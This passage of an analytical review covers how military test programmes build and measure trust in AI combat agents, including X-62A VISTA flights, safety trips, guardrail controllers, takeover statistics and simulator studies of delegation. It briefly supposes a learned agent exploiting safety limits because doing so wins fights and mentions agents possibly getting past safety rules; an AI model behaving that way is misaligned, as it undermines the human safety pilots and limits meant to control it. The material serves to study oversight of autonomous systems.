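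Pilots found the advantage marker useful, and some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. This fits Okamura and Yamada's advice to show a cue only when trust needs correcting. In 2006, however, McGuirl and Sarter improved trust calibration by continuously showing how confident a system was and how its confidence had changed. How busy the person is may explain the difference, since a constant display takes a pilot's attention even when it shows nothing new.

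The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor warns that it must be reliable to be useful. It would be hard to check as well. Suppose the display has shown 75 per cent in 50 separate fights. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the share that the agent wins could easily differ from it by

2 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. Fifty fights could barely distinguish a true 75 per cent from 65. The number also leaves out half of the comparison the pilot needs. A reading of 20 per cent may be a reason to take over, or it may mean that the position is terrible and a human would do worse.

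The manoeuvre warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated the display, and Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight. That seems right, because SoarTech built the display in virtual reality, where pilots see a hard turn but don't feel it. In a jet they do feel it, and a person who isn't flying can't brace for a turn they don't know about. If the warning reduced nausea, pilots might spend less time looking outside, and the cross-check ratio would improve even if they trusted the agent no more than before.

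Testing the cues also showed that the agents reassessed the fight several times a second, too fast for anyone to read, so the designers had to slow the display down. But a slower display can be out of date, because an aircraft turning at 15 degrees a second turns 45 degrees in three seconds. The agents also supplied different kinds of data, so a display that worked with one might lack the data it needed from another. Taylor adds that a poor display could reduce trust in an agent that is flying well.

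### From trust to attention

In January 2023 the Test Pilot School used simulators for what DARPA called a "Trust Capstone", ahead of planned trust flights in the X-62A, where software itself moves the controls. In 2024 two L-29s spent 30 days at Edwards Air Force Base in California supporting "Have Fortitude", a school research project on trust in autonomy for ACE (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*).

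Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, then tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the agent and their other work. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres with agents that the researchers "simulated to be in control", and did combat-related tasks other than flying. They did this with and without the system. Smith and Schnell recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. According to their abstract, task performance and trust rose with the system, and cognitive workload fell.

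This result is favorable for both workload and performance, and it comes from real flight. Its value to a squadron depends on the size of the changes, because a small gain might not justify adding another system to an already crowded cockpit.

Higher trust is harder to count as a success because, as Taylor notes, calibration must sometimes mean telling the user to trust the system less. More trust may have been appropriate if the simulated agent flew well throughout. But if trust would have risen just as much with a poor agent, the system is making pilots comfortable regardless of how well the agent flies, which is dangerous. A stronger test would vary the agent's skill without telling the pilots and check whether they trust it less and take over more often when it gets worse.

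The shift from trust to attention is still sensible. An eye tracker measures fairly directly whether the pilot has looked at the fight in the last 20 seconds, but it gives only an uncertain idea of how the pilot feels about the agent. A system that reminds a pilot to check the fight needs only to know where the pilot has looked. However, the reminders would make the cross-check ratio less useful as a sign of trust, because some of the pilot's glances would be responses to them.

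The aircraft could also adapt instead of the pilot. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automatic safety limit whose strength depends on the operator's measured attention. An aircraft might, for instance, keep a wider margin from obstacles while the operator is busy with something else. This would be a problem in a dogfight, because the purpose of ACE is to let the pilot attend to other things, and an aircraft that became more cautious whenever its pilot looked away would fly cautiously for most of the fight.

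## Testing AI pilots in a crewed fighter: the X-62A

In the L-29, a safety pilot carried out the AI's commands by hand. In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force let software move a fighter's controls directly. The aircraft was the X-62A, also known as VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base. The AI agents had learned to fight in simulation, so nobody could list in advance everything they would do.

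### A fighter that imitates other aircraft

The X-62A dates from the 1990s and was originally used to imitate other aircraft. The pilot's stick movements go to a computer model of another aircraft, and the flight controls make the X-62A move as that aircraft would. An upgrade in 2022 added enough computing power to run learned agents. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, who explains that an agent sends commands to the aircraft as if to a simulated model of it. This suits an agent that has only flown a simulated aircraft, because engineers can make the real one behave fairly similarly to the simulated one.

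If an AI agent does something dangerous, the X-62A's safety pilot can disconnect it and fly home, whereas an uncrewed prototype might crash. The X-62A let the ACE programme skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which DARPA estimates saved a year or more. However, having a crew limits the tests, since the agent can't pull more g than the people aboard can stand.

### From simulation to flight and back

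EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied dogfighting agents for the December 2022 flights. Shield AI later described its process in a company blog post, *Autonomy for the World*. Together with Air Force accounts, the post gives a fairly clear picture of how an agent got into the air, though the other three organisations may have worked differently.

1. The agent trains by reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Shield AI's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a "league" of increasingly capable opponents.
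2. Engineers and fighter pilots check the results. Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90 per cent of fights that it began with the advantage, and to be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. It also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it aimed the gun.
3. The agent runs on the ground while connected to real aircraft hardware. This can expose faults, such as a delayed signal, that a purely simulated aircraft wouldn't have.
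4. In flight, someone aboard switches the agent on for a planned test point.
5. If the aircraft gets too close to a safety limit, it disconnects the agent automatically. The safety pilot can also disconnect it at any time.
6. Afterwards, pilots and engineers review the flight, change the agent and send the new version through the checks again. Edwards Air Force Base's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* reports that updated agents sometimes flew within 14 hours.

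On early flights, pilots told Shield AI that its agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the target, and engineers built it into the agent's training. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures. The example shows the limits of the targets in step 2, because an agent can win nine in ten simulated fights and still fly in a way a pilot would call unsafe.

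### Limits on what the agent may do

"Safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, automatically protect the X-62A. The trips monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the publication that this can be "disconcerting", because things still look bad for a moment before they slowly improve.

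The team did not change the safety trips when it installed the agents. This was sensible because well-tested software then protected against untested software. Gray says every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. That rating covers the agent, the trips and the safety pilot together, so it is little evidence of how safe the agent would be alone.

Dogfights also needed their own limits. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The fight would end if an aircraft broke either limit.

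A safety pilot can't always react fast enough to make such limits unnecessary. In head-on passes, the X-62A and its opponent came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed and they were on a collision course, they would have met in

2,000 ft / 1,760 ft per second ≈ 1.1 seconds

That is well under the two seconds that the Auto-GCAS research allowed for an alert pilot to react. So at close range, the crew depends on both aircraft already being on safe paths and on limits that take effect early.

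A safety trip ends the test point. Another approach is to let the flight continue and correct the command just enough to keep the aircraft safe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of such a system on the X-62A in September 2024. It uses a "control barrier function", a mathematical rule that tightens as the margin shrinks. In the simplest form, if *h* is the height above a minimum altitude, the rule is

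d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a constant that the designers choose. With *α* at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 200 feet per second, and one that is 100 feet above it at no more than 10. A real aircraft can't change its descent instantly, so the tested system, called Guardrails, blends the incoming command with one from a backup controller.

Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. However, a human pilot gave the commands, and a learned agent might behave differently near a limit. For instance, it might fly along the limit for minutes at a time because doing so wins fights.

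It can help to test the limits separately from the agent. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned flight test of an AI-controlled wingman, proposed extra flights in which a prewritten script replaced the neural network. A script can fly the aircraft straight toward a limit, whereas a well-trained network might never go near one and so leave the protection untested.

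### The flights of 2022 and 2023

AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range, and DARPA's agents fought simulated opponents in dogfights. Engineers could switch from one team's software to the other's in minutes.

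DARPA's programme made 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, a total that overlaps with the 12 flights of the December campaign. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those months. The War Zone adds that the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

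In September 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A in a practice dogfight against a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first such test in the air. The agent began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. Two people were aboard the X-62A throughout.

Officials withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at the time, told reporters that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. This is a fair reason not to treat the score as the main result, but without the score, outsiders cannot judge how well the agents fought.

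Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 and started the AI agent about a dozen times with a button on his stick. He said the agent was in "roughly an even fight" with a pilot who had 2,000 to 3,000 flying hours, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). Kendall strongly supported the technology, but he also said it was "not quite ready yet", which makes his account more believable. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader* (2024), describes some versions as already beating human pilots but gives no numbers.

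Shield AI's president told The War Zone that its fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of engagements. He didn't say who the opponents were or whether the fights took place in simulation. The figure is hard to reconcile with Kendall's description of an "even fight", but Kendall watched three versions, and they may not all have been Shield AI's.

### What a record without takeovers can prove

Kohler reports that test pilots never had to use the safety switch during "the dogfights over Edwards". This claim covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights, and only the pilot's switch. A safety trip can also disconnect the agent automatically, and the claim doesn't rule that out. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* separately reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during Kendall's flight.

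Suppose, generously, that none of the 21 flights had a takeover. If each flight had the same chance *p* of one, and the flights were independent, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)²¹. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

So a perfect record over 21 flights would still be compatible with a takeover on about 13 per cent of flights, or roughly one in eight. The same calculation for other numbers of flights gives:

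| Flights, none with a takeover | 95% upper bound on the takeover rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even the 13 per cent figure is too favourable, because it holds only if the same agent flew every time. The team kept changing the software, and crews could switch between versions of an agent in the air, so one flight might have tested several. If the 21 flights had been divided equally among seven versions, the last version would have had only three flights, and its upper bound would be 63 per cent.

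Much of the evidence from earlier flights probably still applies to a new version of the agent that differs only slightly from the old one. Most changes are meant to improve the agent, but we can't tell from the number of flights whether a particular change did. The number of changed lines isn't much help either, because a small change can have a large effect, and many changes may have concerned how the agent connected to the aircraft rather than how it fought.

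A takeover is also not an accident, and a cautious safety pilot may disconnect an agent that would have recovered. The takeover statistics are therefore not evidence that the X-62A was dangerous to fly in. There were too few flights to establish how often an agent would need a person to step in.

### Where simulation and flight differ

Flight tests are slow, so most of the evidence about an agent has to come from simulation. After the December 2022 flights, DARPA reported "some differences" from the simulated results, and Hefron said gaps remained after the September 2023 dogfights. Neither account gives details.

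An experiment with a small uncrewed aircraft gives a clearer example. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller that was trained in simulation to intercept a target, then tested in real flight against a virtual one. Each simulated attempt ended when the aircraft reached the target, so the controller had no experience of what to do next. In real flight it could still intercept the target, but the flight continued afterward. On three of six attempts against a stationary target, the aircraft flew through the target and then turned aggressively to find it again. On another attempt, it reduced the throttle for an unusually long time.

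That turn resulted from how the researchers set up the task, so better aerodynamic data would not have prevented it. Other gaps come from the aircraft model. An agent trained on the F-35 simulator that misled the Eglin pilot could practise the wrong recovery millions of times, and that recovery would succeed in every simulated test.

Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and flight by feeding flight data back into the simulator, as the X-62A team does, but this corrects only the differences that have already appeared in flight. Gray told the Associated Press that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". That is somewhat exaggerated, since simulation weeds out many bad agents, but it accurately describes how little anyone knows about the differences that haven't appeared yet.

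### Missile evasion and a live target

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, listed real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat as things X-62A testing still lacked. Flights since then have addressed a few of these gaps.

In the Have Remy project, which ran through 2025, Test Pilot School students worked with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division on an agent that evades missiles. When the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, the agent manoeuvred without any action from the pilot, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). One participant, First Lieutenant James Wang, sat in the front seat while neither he nor the pilot behind him was flying, and he told Aerospace America that the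 flight was "extremely nauseating".

Most of the claims about the agent's performance come from its maker. In *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), Lockheed Martin reports billions of simulated missions, more than 100 test points in flight and "robust" transfer from simulation to the real aircraft. The company doesn't say how many of the simulated missiles hit. How much a successful escape shows about the agent also depends on how realistically the simulated missile behaved. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that the company left it unclear whether the flights were part of a repeated cycle of training and testing. If they were, the test points come from several versions of the agent.

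Have Remy also tested software that monitors whether an agent is behaving in flight as it did in simulation. This software could be more useful than the evasion. It could warn the crew of a change in the agent's behavior before the agent breaks a limit, but only if it can distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones.

In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT gave an agent data from a real sensor, an infrared pod on the X-62A that tracked a T-38 jet trainer. The agent used the data to fly into position to intercept the T-38. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the Air Force and the manufacturer both give a total of 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

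Only the manufacturer claims that the agent did this "effectively and reliably", in Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company doesn't say how many intercepts the agent attempted. If it attempted exactly 27, all independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 10 per cent. But intercepts on the same flight probably shared the same weather, target pilot and software. Counting by flight gives eight successes and an upper bound of 31 per cent, and the true uncertainty probably lies between the two. The company also doesn't say whether the T-38 tried to escape, so HAVE HEAT tested the agent with real sensors but may not have tested it against an uncooperative opponent.

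A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. The team also installed an agent from an outside company, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), EIN Presswire's copy of the Air Force's release. Safety rules are most useful if they work with any company's agent, including one whose inner workings the X-62A team can't inspect. The release doesn't report how often the rules intervened or whether an agent ever got past them.

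The Air Force can now run these tests on more than one aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown an F-16 converted under the VENOM programme. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot switches between human and AI control. With several such aircraft, testers could complete test flights much faster and fly the same version of an agent often enough to produce more meaningful statistics.

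### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Developmental testers normally check an aircraft against its specification, but nobody can write a specification that covers every position in a dogfight. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, instead defined trust for ACE as the agent achieving the aims of the fight while keeping to the rules that human pilots follow in training. This gives testers something definite to grade, although an agent can follow every rule and still make a tactically poor turn. The programme reported no violations of the rules.

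When engineers change one part of ordinary software, they can often trace which other parts it affects. This is harder after retraining a neural network, because the same weights influence behaviour in many situations. Training an agent to approach more gently for a gunshot could also change how it defends itself, so testers have to repeat old tests as well as try the new behaviour. They can rerun thousands of simulated fights overnight but only a few in the air, and those few should include the cases where flight and simulation have differed before.

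The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect in December 2024 and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how (CSIAC, 2025). The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier, developmental stage. The department has since released a companion on autonomous systems, dated September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2026).

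The Defense Department's testing office says on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively and that the tools for assessing them are still emerging. It recommends evaluating autonomous systems repeatedly as their abilities grow. A separate policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires tests after later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. That is a reasonable minimum, but an agent can become worse at air combat even if all its safety features still work.

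Valpiani said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned software for flight-critical systems, partly because people can't fully understand how it reaches its decisions. The X-62A could still fly with an uncertified agent because the agent never had final authority over the controls. An uncrewed aircraft can have the same kind of automatic limits, but it has no safety pilot to take over when a limit disconnects the agent.

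## Simulator experiments on handing over tasks and commanding drones

A pilot who commands uncrewed aircraft has to keep deciding whether to leave a job to the machine or do it personally. The X-62A flights offer little evidence about that decision. Simulators are better for studying it because researchers can deliberately make the automation fail, repeat the failure with the next pilot and record every switch the pilot touches. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has run two such experiments with military pilots. The US Air Force, the training company CAE and the French air force have each run one.

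### What the trust questionnaires ask

Some trust questionnaires ask about a person's general tendency to trust machines, which psychologists call trait trust. Others ask about the machine the person has just used, which they call state trust. These experiments used six main scales:

| Scale | When the person answers | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire | Before the experiment | Agreement with 6 general statements, from 1 to 5 |
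| Checklist for Trust between People and Automation | After each trial | 12 ratings of trust and distrust, from 1 to 7 |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | After each trial | 9 ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well the system performs and how well the person understands it |
| Reliance Intentions Scale | After each trial | Willingness to rely on the system, from 1 to 7 |
| Trust Perception Scale | After each mission | 12 ratings, from 0 to 100, of qualities such as dependability |
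| Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) | During the mission | One rating, from 1 to 5 |

Only the first measures trait trust. A pilot can agree with one of its statements, "Generally, I trust automated systems", while distrusting the radar warning receiver in their own aircraft.

### Seventeen aviators with four jobs at once

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether such answers predict what pilots do. They recruited 17 active-duty Army aviators, who had flown an average of about 2,190 hours. The aviators sat at a desktop program, originally developed from a NASA one, and did four jobs at once:

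- keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick
- moving fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level
- responding to warning lights
- listening for their own call sign and retuning the radio when told to

Automation was available for every job. An aviator could switch it on unprompted, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or accept a prompt that appeared when performance fell too low, which they call compliance. They defined reliance as the share of time the automation was on. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

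Aviators who used the automation more had higher task scores, by about one point for each extra 10 per cent of time with it on, but they didn't rate their workload any lower. Ranes and colleagues think this is because the aviators kept monitoring the tasks they had handed over, which is plausible. The team recorded eye movements that could test this explanation but did not analyse them for the report.

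Trait trust predicted state trust, though the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). Neither kind of trust predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. Delegation depended much more on the kind of job. Across all trials, there were 68 chances to delegate each job. The aviators delegated the fuel job 59 times and tracking 51 times, but the radio only 25 times and the lights 24 times. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

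Whether the automation was 70 or 90 per cent reliable had no clear effect on how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. The aviators may also have been unable to tell the two apart, because the program created the difference partly by changing how quickly the automation responded, and they had only five minutes to notice this while doing four jobs.

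### Why stated trust may not predict reliance

Each aviator gave one trust score for a whole trial but decided separately whether to hand over each of four jobs, and could trust the automation with fuel but not the radio. Whether aviators delegate a job also depends on how well they can do it unaided. Someone who finds the warning lights easy has little reason to hand them over, however good the automation is.

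The stakes were also low, since a failure meant losing only a few points. An aviator who distrusts automation might try it under those conditions but refuse it in a helicopter near the ground.

The sample was also small, at 17 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between trait trust and reliance were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated, though it is good evidence that a trust questionnaire can't replace a record of use.

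Ranes and colleagues also found that pilots used automation for longer when they delegated a task than when they accepted a prompt to automate it, and they conclude that a sense of control encourages lasting reliance. A simpler explanation is that pilots can delegate in the first second of a trial, whereas a prompt appears only after performance has dropped, which leaves less time for the automation to run. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare delegated and prompted automation that started at the same point in a trial.

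### Who moves the switch, and what the display shows

The Army laboratory's other experiment let the machine take over a task without the aviator's approval. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues added a controller to the same kind of program. The controller estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way, using a model of 192 combinations. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the controller chose the task whose removal should reduce workload most, and when the estimate fell below a lower limit, it chose a task to give back.

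Twenty-four Army aviators each did four ten-minute sessions, one in each combination of two displays and two kinds of handover. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the automated controller made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. The opaque display had only the switches. The transparent display added a panel with the workload estimate, the limits and some control over how the controller made its decisions. The automation was about 80 per cent reliable throughout.

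From time to time the program froze for questions that measured situation awareness. The comprehension and projection scores in this table run from 0 to 1. Higher is better for these scores and for the efficiency and radio scores.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
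| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| TOAST, performance | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| TOAST, understanding | 5.16 | 5.10 | 4.96 | 5.05 |
| Gaze on the fuel job while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handover as the default. Their own averages don't support the preference for opaque displays. Multitasking efficiency was higher with the transparent display and projection was much higher, and both differences were statistically significant. The aviators' NASA-TLX ratings were almost the same with either display.

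It isn't clear where the error lies. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of some scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, and someone may have misread the direction of the result. But they didn't reverse the projection scores. Swapped column labels wouldn't fully explain the error either, because the opaque display has better comprehension and projection in the text, while each display is better on one of the two in the table. Until someone rechecks the data, designers shouldn't hide information from pilots based on this experiment.

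The extra panel also did not make aviators feel they understood the system better. This may be because it showed the controller's estimate of how busy the aviator was, which an aviator may not need to know, but did not show how far to trust the automation's next radio setting.

The results on handover are more consistent. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 with voluntary handover and 0.64 with forced, and radio scores were also much better when handover was voluntary. Memory may explain part of the comprehension result, because one of the questions was which jobs had been automated in the previous round, and people tend to remember switches they have moved themselves.

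The evidence on trust is weaker than the report's conclusions suggest. A combined analysis of all the trust measures favoured voluntary handover. Of the individual measures, only gaze at the automated fuel job differed, and only just (*p* = 0.049), while the TOAST scores did not. Gaze is an uncertain sign of trust, as the L-29 experiments showed. An obvious alternative explanation is that aviators kept watching the fuel job because the controller might hand it back without warning.

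This forced handover was also extreme, since the aviators couldn't override it. F-16 pilots, who can override Auto-GCAS or switch it off, came to trust it highly.

### One faulty drone among four

When a pilot commands several machines, an error by one may lower the pilot's trust in the rest. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. In 2009 Keller and Rice found that errors by an unreliable aid lowered people's trust in a reliable one beside it. Until recently, the evidence came from laboratory tasks, mostly with students.

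*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, an Air Force study led by Joseph Lyons of AFRL, tested the effect on fighter pilots. According to Dolan (2024), *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, 13 pilots, some of them retired, each flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. They watched four CCAs, reported any odd behaviour and then chose one to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one CCA made errors.

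*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, by Mator and Piper, appears to describe the same experiment while it was under way. The team planned to test 16 pilots. The faulty CCA lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager did so over the headset. In some scenarios all four aircraft had the same name, SNAKE or LION, and in others there were two of each. The researchers thought pilots might find it easier to keep trusting a LION if the faulty aircraft was a SNAKE.

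Each pilot saw 24 aircraft: 4 were faulty, 12 were reliable but flew beside a faulty one, and 8 flew in groups without a fault. A pull-down effect would have made pilots trust the 12 less than the 8, but the researchers found no significant drop. Pilots reported more workload from the faulty CCA and less from the ones they trusted more. The names made no difference, which surprised Lyons, although he thought the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to care about aircraft type.

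The result doesn't show that the effect is absent in fighter pilots. Suppose that the drop in trust varies from pilot to pilot with a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale. This figure is invented, but not unreasonable. With 13 pilots, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average drop is

2.18 × 1 / √13 ≈ 0.6 points

If the measured average were exactly zero, the study would rule out a drop of a full point but not a drop of half a point. Researchers would need about 64 pilots to reduce the margin to a quarter of a point. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was "pretty small" and that others need to replicate the findings.

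The choice of a CCA for the strike can't settle the matter either. Pilots had to pick one of the four, so even a pilot who had lost faith in all of them would probably have picked one of the three that had flown well. The choice would have revealed more if the pilots had also been able to attack the target themselves. Myers (2025), in *Fights On*, describes further Air Force research on how managing several uncrewed fighters affects a pilot's decisions, including the moment when the pilot orders them to attack.

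The fault was also mild and easy to attribute to a single aircraft. Pilots might react differently to a fault that suggests a problem in the software all four share, and pull-down can then be correct. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the software has a hidden flaw. With the flaw, each CCA makes a serious error on 30 per cent of missions, and without it on 2 per cent. Before the mission, the pilot should therefore expect each aircraft to have about a 5 per cent chance of error. If exactly one of the four then errs, the chance of a shared flaw rises to about 38 per cent and the expected error rate of every aircraft to about 13 per cent, so the pilot should trust the other three less than before.

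F-16 pilots seem to have reasoned like this when they blamed Auto-GCAS faults on hardware. A pilot commanding four drones would need to know which kind of fault had occurred, but nobody in the simulator had to work that out.

### A trust score on the cockpit tablet

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) made the machine's advice wrong much more often. Both work for CAE, which paid for the study. They tested 28 people in an F-16 simulator. Half were experienced military pilots and half had almost no flying experience. Each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences, commanding four CCAs from a tablet.

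Every mission had five contacts, which could be real targets or decoys. The CCAs combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each contact. Participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack, but they could also open the data from each CCA and check the score themselves. Scielzo and Lin kept the tablet's layout the same and varied whether the confidence scores were accurate and whether participants also had to steer around fishing boats that turned hostile.

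A small panel on the tablet held the running trust score, CONS. Participants could enter a number from 1 to 5 at any time, and the panel blinked if they had entered nothing for 45 seconds. This could give about 20 ratings in a full mission, compared with one from a questionnaire. After each decision, the tablet showed whether the contact had been a target. A second version of the score gave more weight to ratings entered soon after this feedback.

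On the weighted version, trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad ones. This version gives more weight to moments when people have just learned that the machine was right or wrong, so it probably exaggerates the gap, but weighting alone is unlikely to explain a difference of almost a point and a half. Participants also followed a larger share of the recommendations when they were good and identified more contacts correctly. The score had a correlation of 0.59 with a modified version of the Trust Perception Scale, so the two measures shared about a third of their variation.

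Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions matter, because trust stayed low when a mission began with bad recommendations, even though later ones were good. In their account of the results, one mission had three bad recommendations followed by two good ones, and another had three good followed by two bad. But the mission that started badly also had more bad recommendations in total, so participants may have been responding to the overall record rather than the order. A fair test would use the same number of good and bad recommendations in both orders. The design table also gives a different order for two of the four missions, which makes the claim even harder to assess.

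The link between trust and performance is weaker than Scielzo and Lin imply in their discussion, where they write that both trust measures were related to performance. The questionnaire correlated with accuracy (0.41) and with following recommendations (0.48), but CONS had no significant relationship with performance. Even the questionnaire's correlations don't show that trust improved performance, because good recommendations raise trust and also make it easier to tell a target from a decoy. Trust and performance would therefore rise together even if trust had no effect.

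The researchers also hoped to measure trust from the pilots' heart rates. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristband, and much of the data was lost. In the remaining data, heart rates showed a statistically significant difference around the moments when pilots learned whether they had been right, but it was only about 7 per cent of a standard deviation, far too small to gauge trust in a cockpit.

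### Four French pilots and a route planner

None of these experiments examined in depth why a pilot trusted the machine too much or too little on a given occasion. Donnot, Hauret and colleagues tried to find out in *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)* by observing a few pilots in detail. They work for the French air force's warfare centre and for Thales, an avionics company.

Four pilots with Mirage 2000 experience flew a simulated attack through hostile territory. They had to stay below 10,000 feet, avoid radar and missiles, hit the target on time and return. An AI-based planner called PathOptim offered up to three kinds of route. Green routes avoided missile sites as far as possible, red routes were the fastest, and amber routes were a compromise. When the situation changed, the pilot had to refresh the planner, choose a route and follow it.

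Missile sites appeared and disappeared during the flight. The pilots also met soldiers with rocket launchers, a threat PathOptim couldn't take into account, as the pilots had been told. Donnot and colleagues replayed each mission with the pilot's eye movements, radio calls and use of the planner, and sorted every event:

| What the pilot did | How the researchers classed it |
|---|---|
| Used the planner when it could help | Trust |
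| Refreshed it but didn't follow a route | Under-trust ("defiance") |
| Neither refreshed it nor followed a route | Under-trust ("distrust") |
| Didn't refresh it when a new route was needed | Over-trust |
| Refreshed it for a threat it couldn't handle | Over-trust |

All four pilots hit the target and survived. They followed PathOptim's routes for 62 to 73 per cent of the flight. The share of events classed as trust ranged from 33 to 82 per cent, and pilots who used the planner more tended to have higher shares. The method partly produces this pattern, because it counts each use of the planner at a helpful moment as an event of trust.

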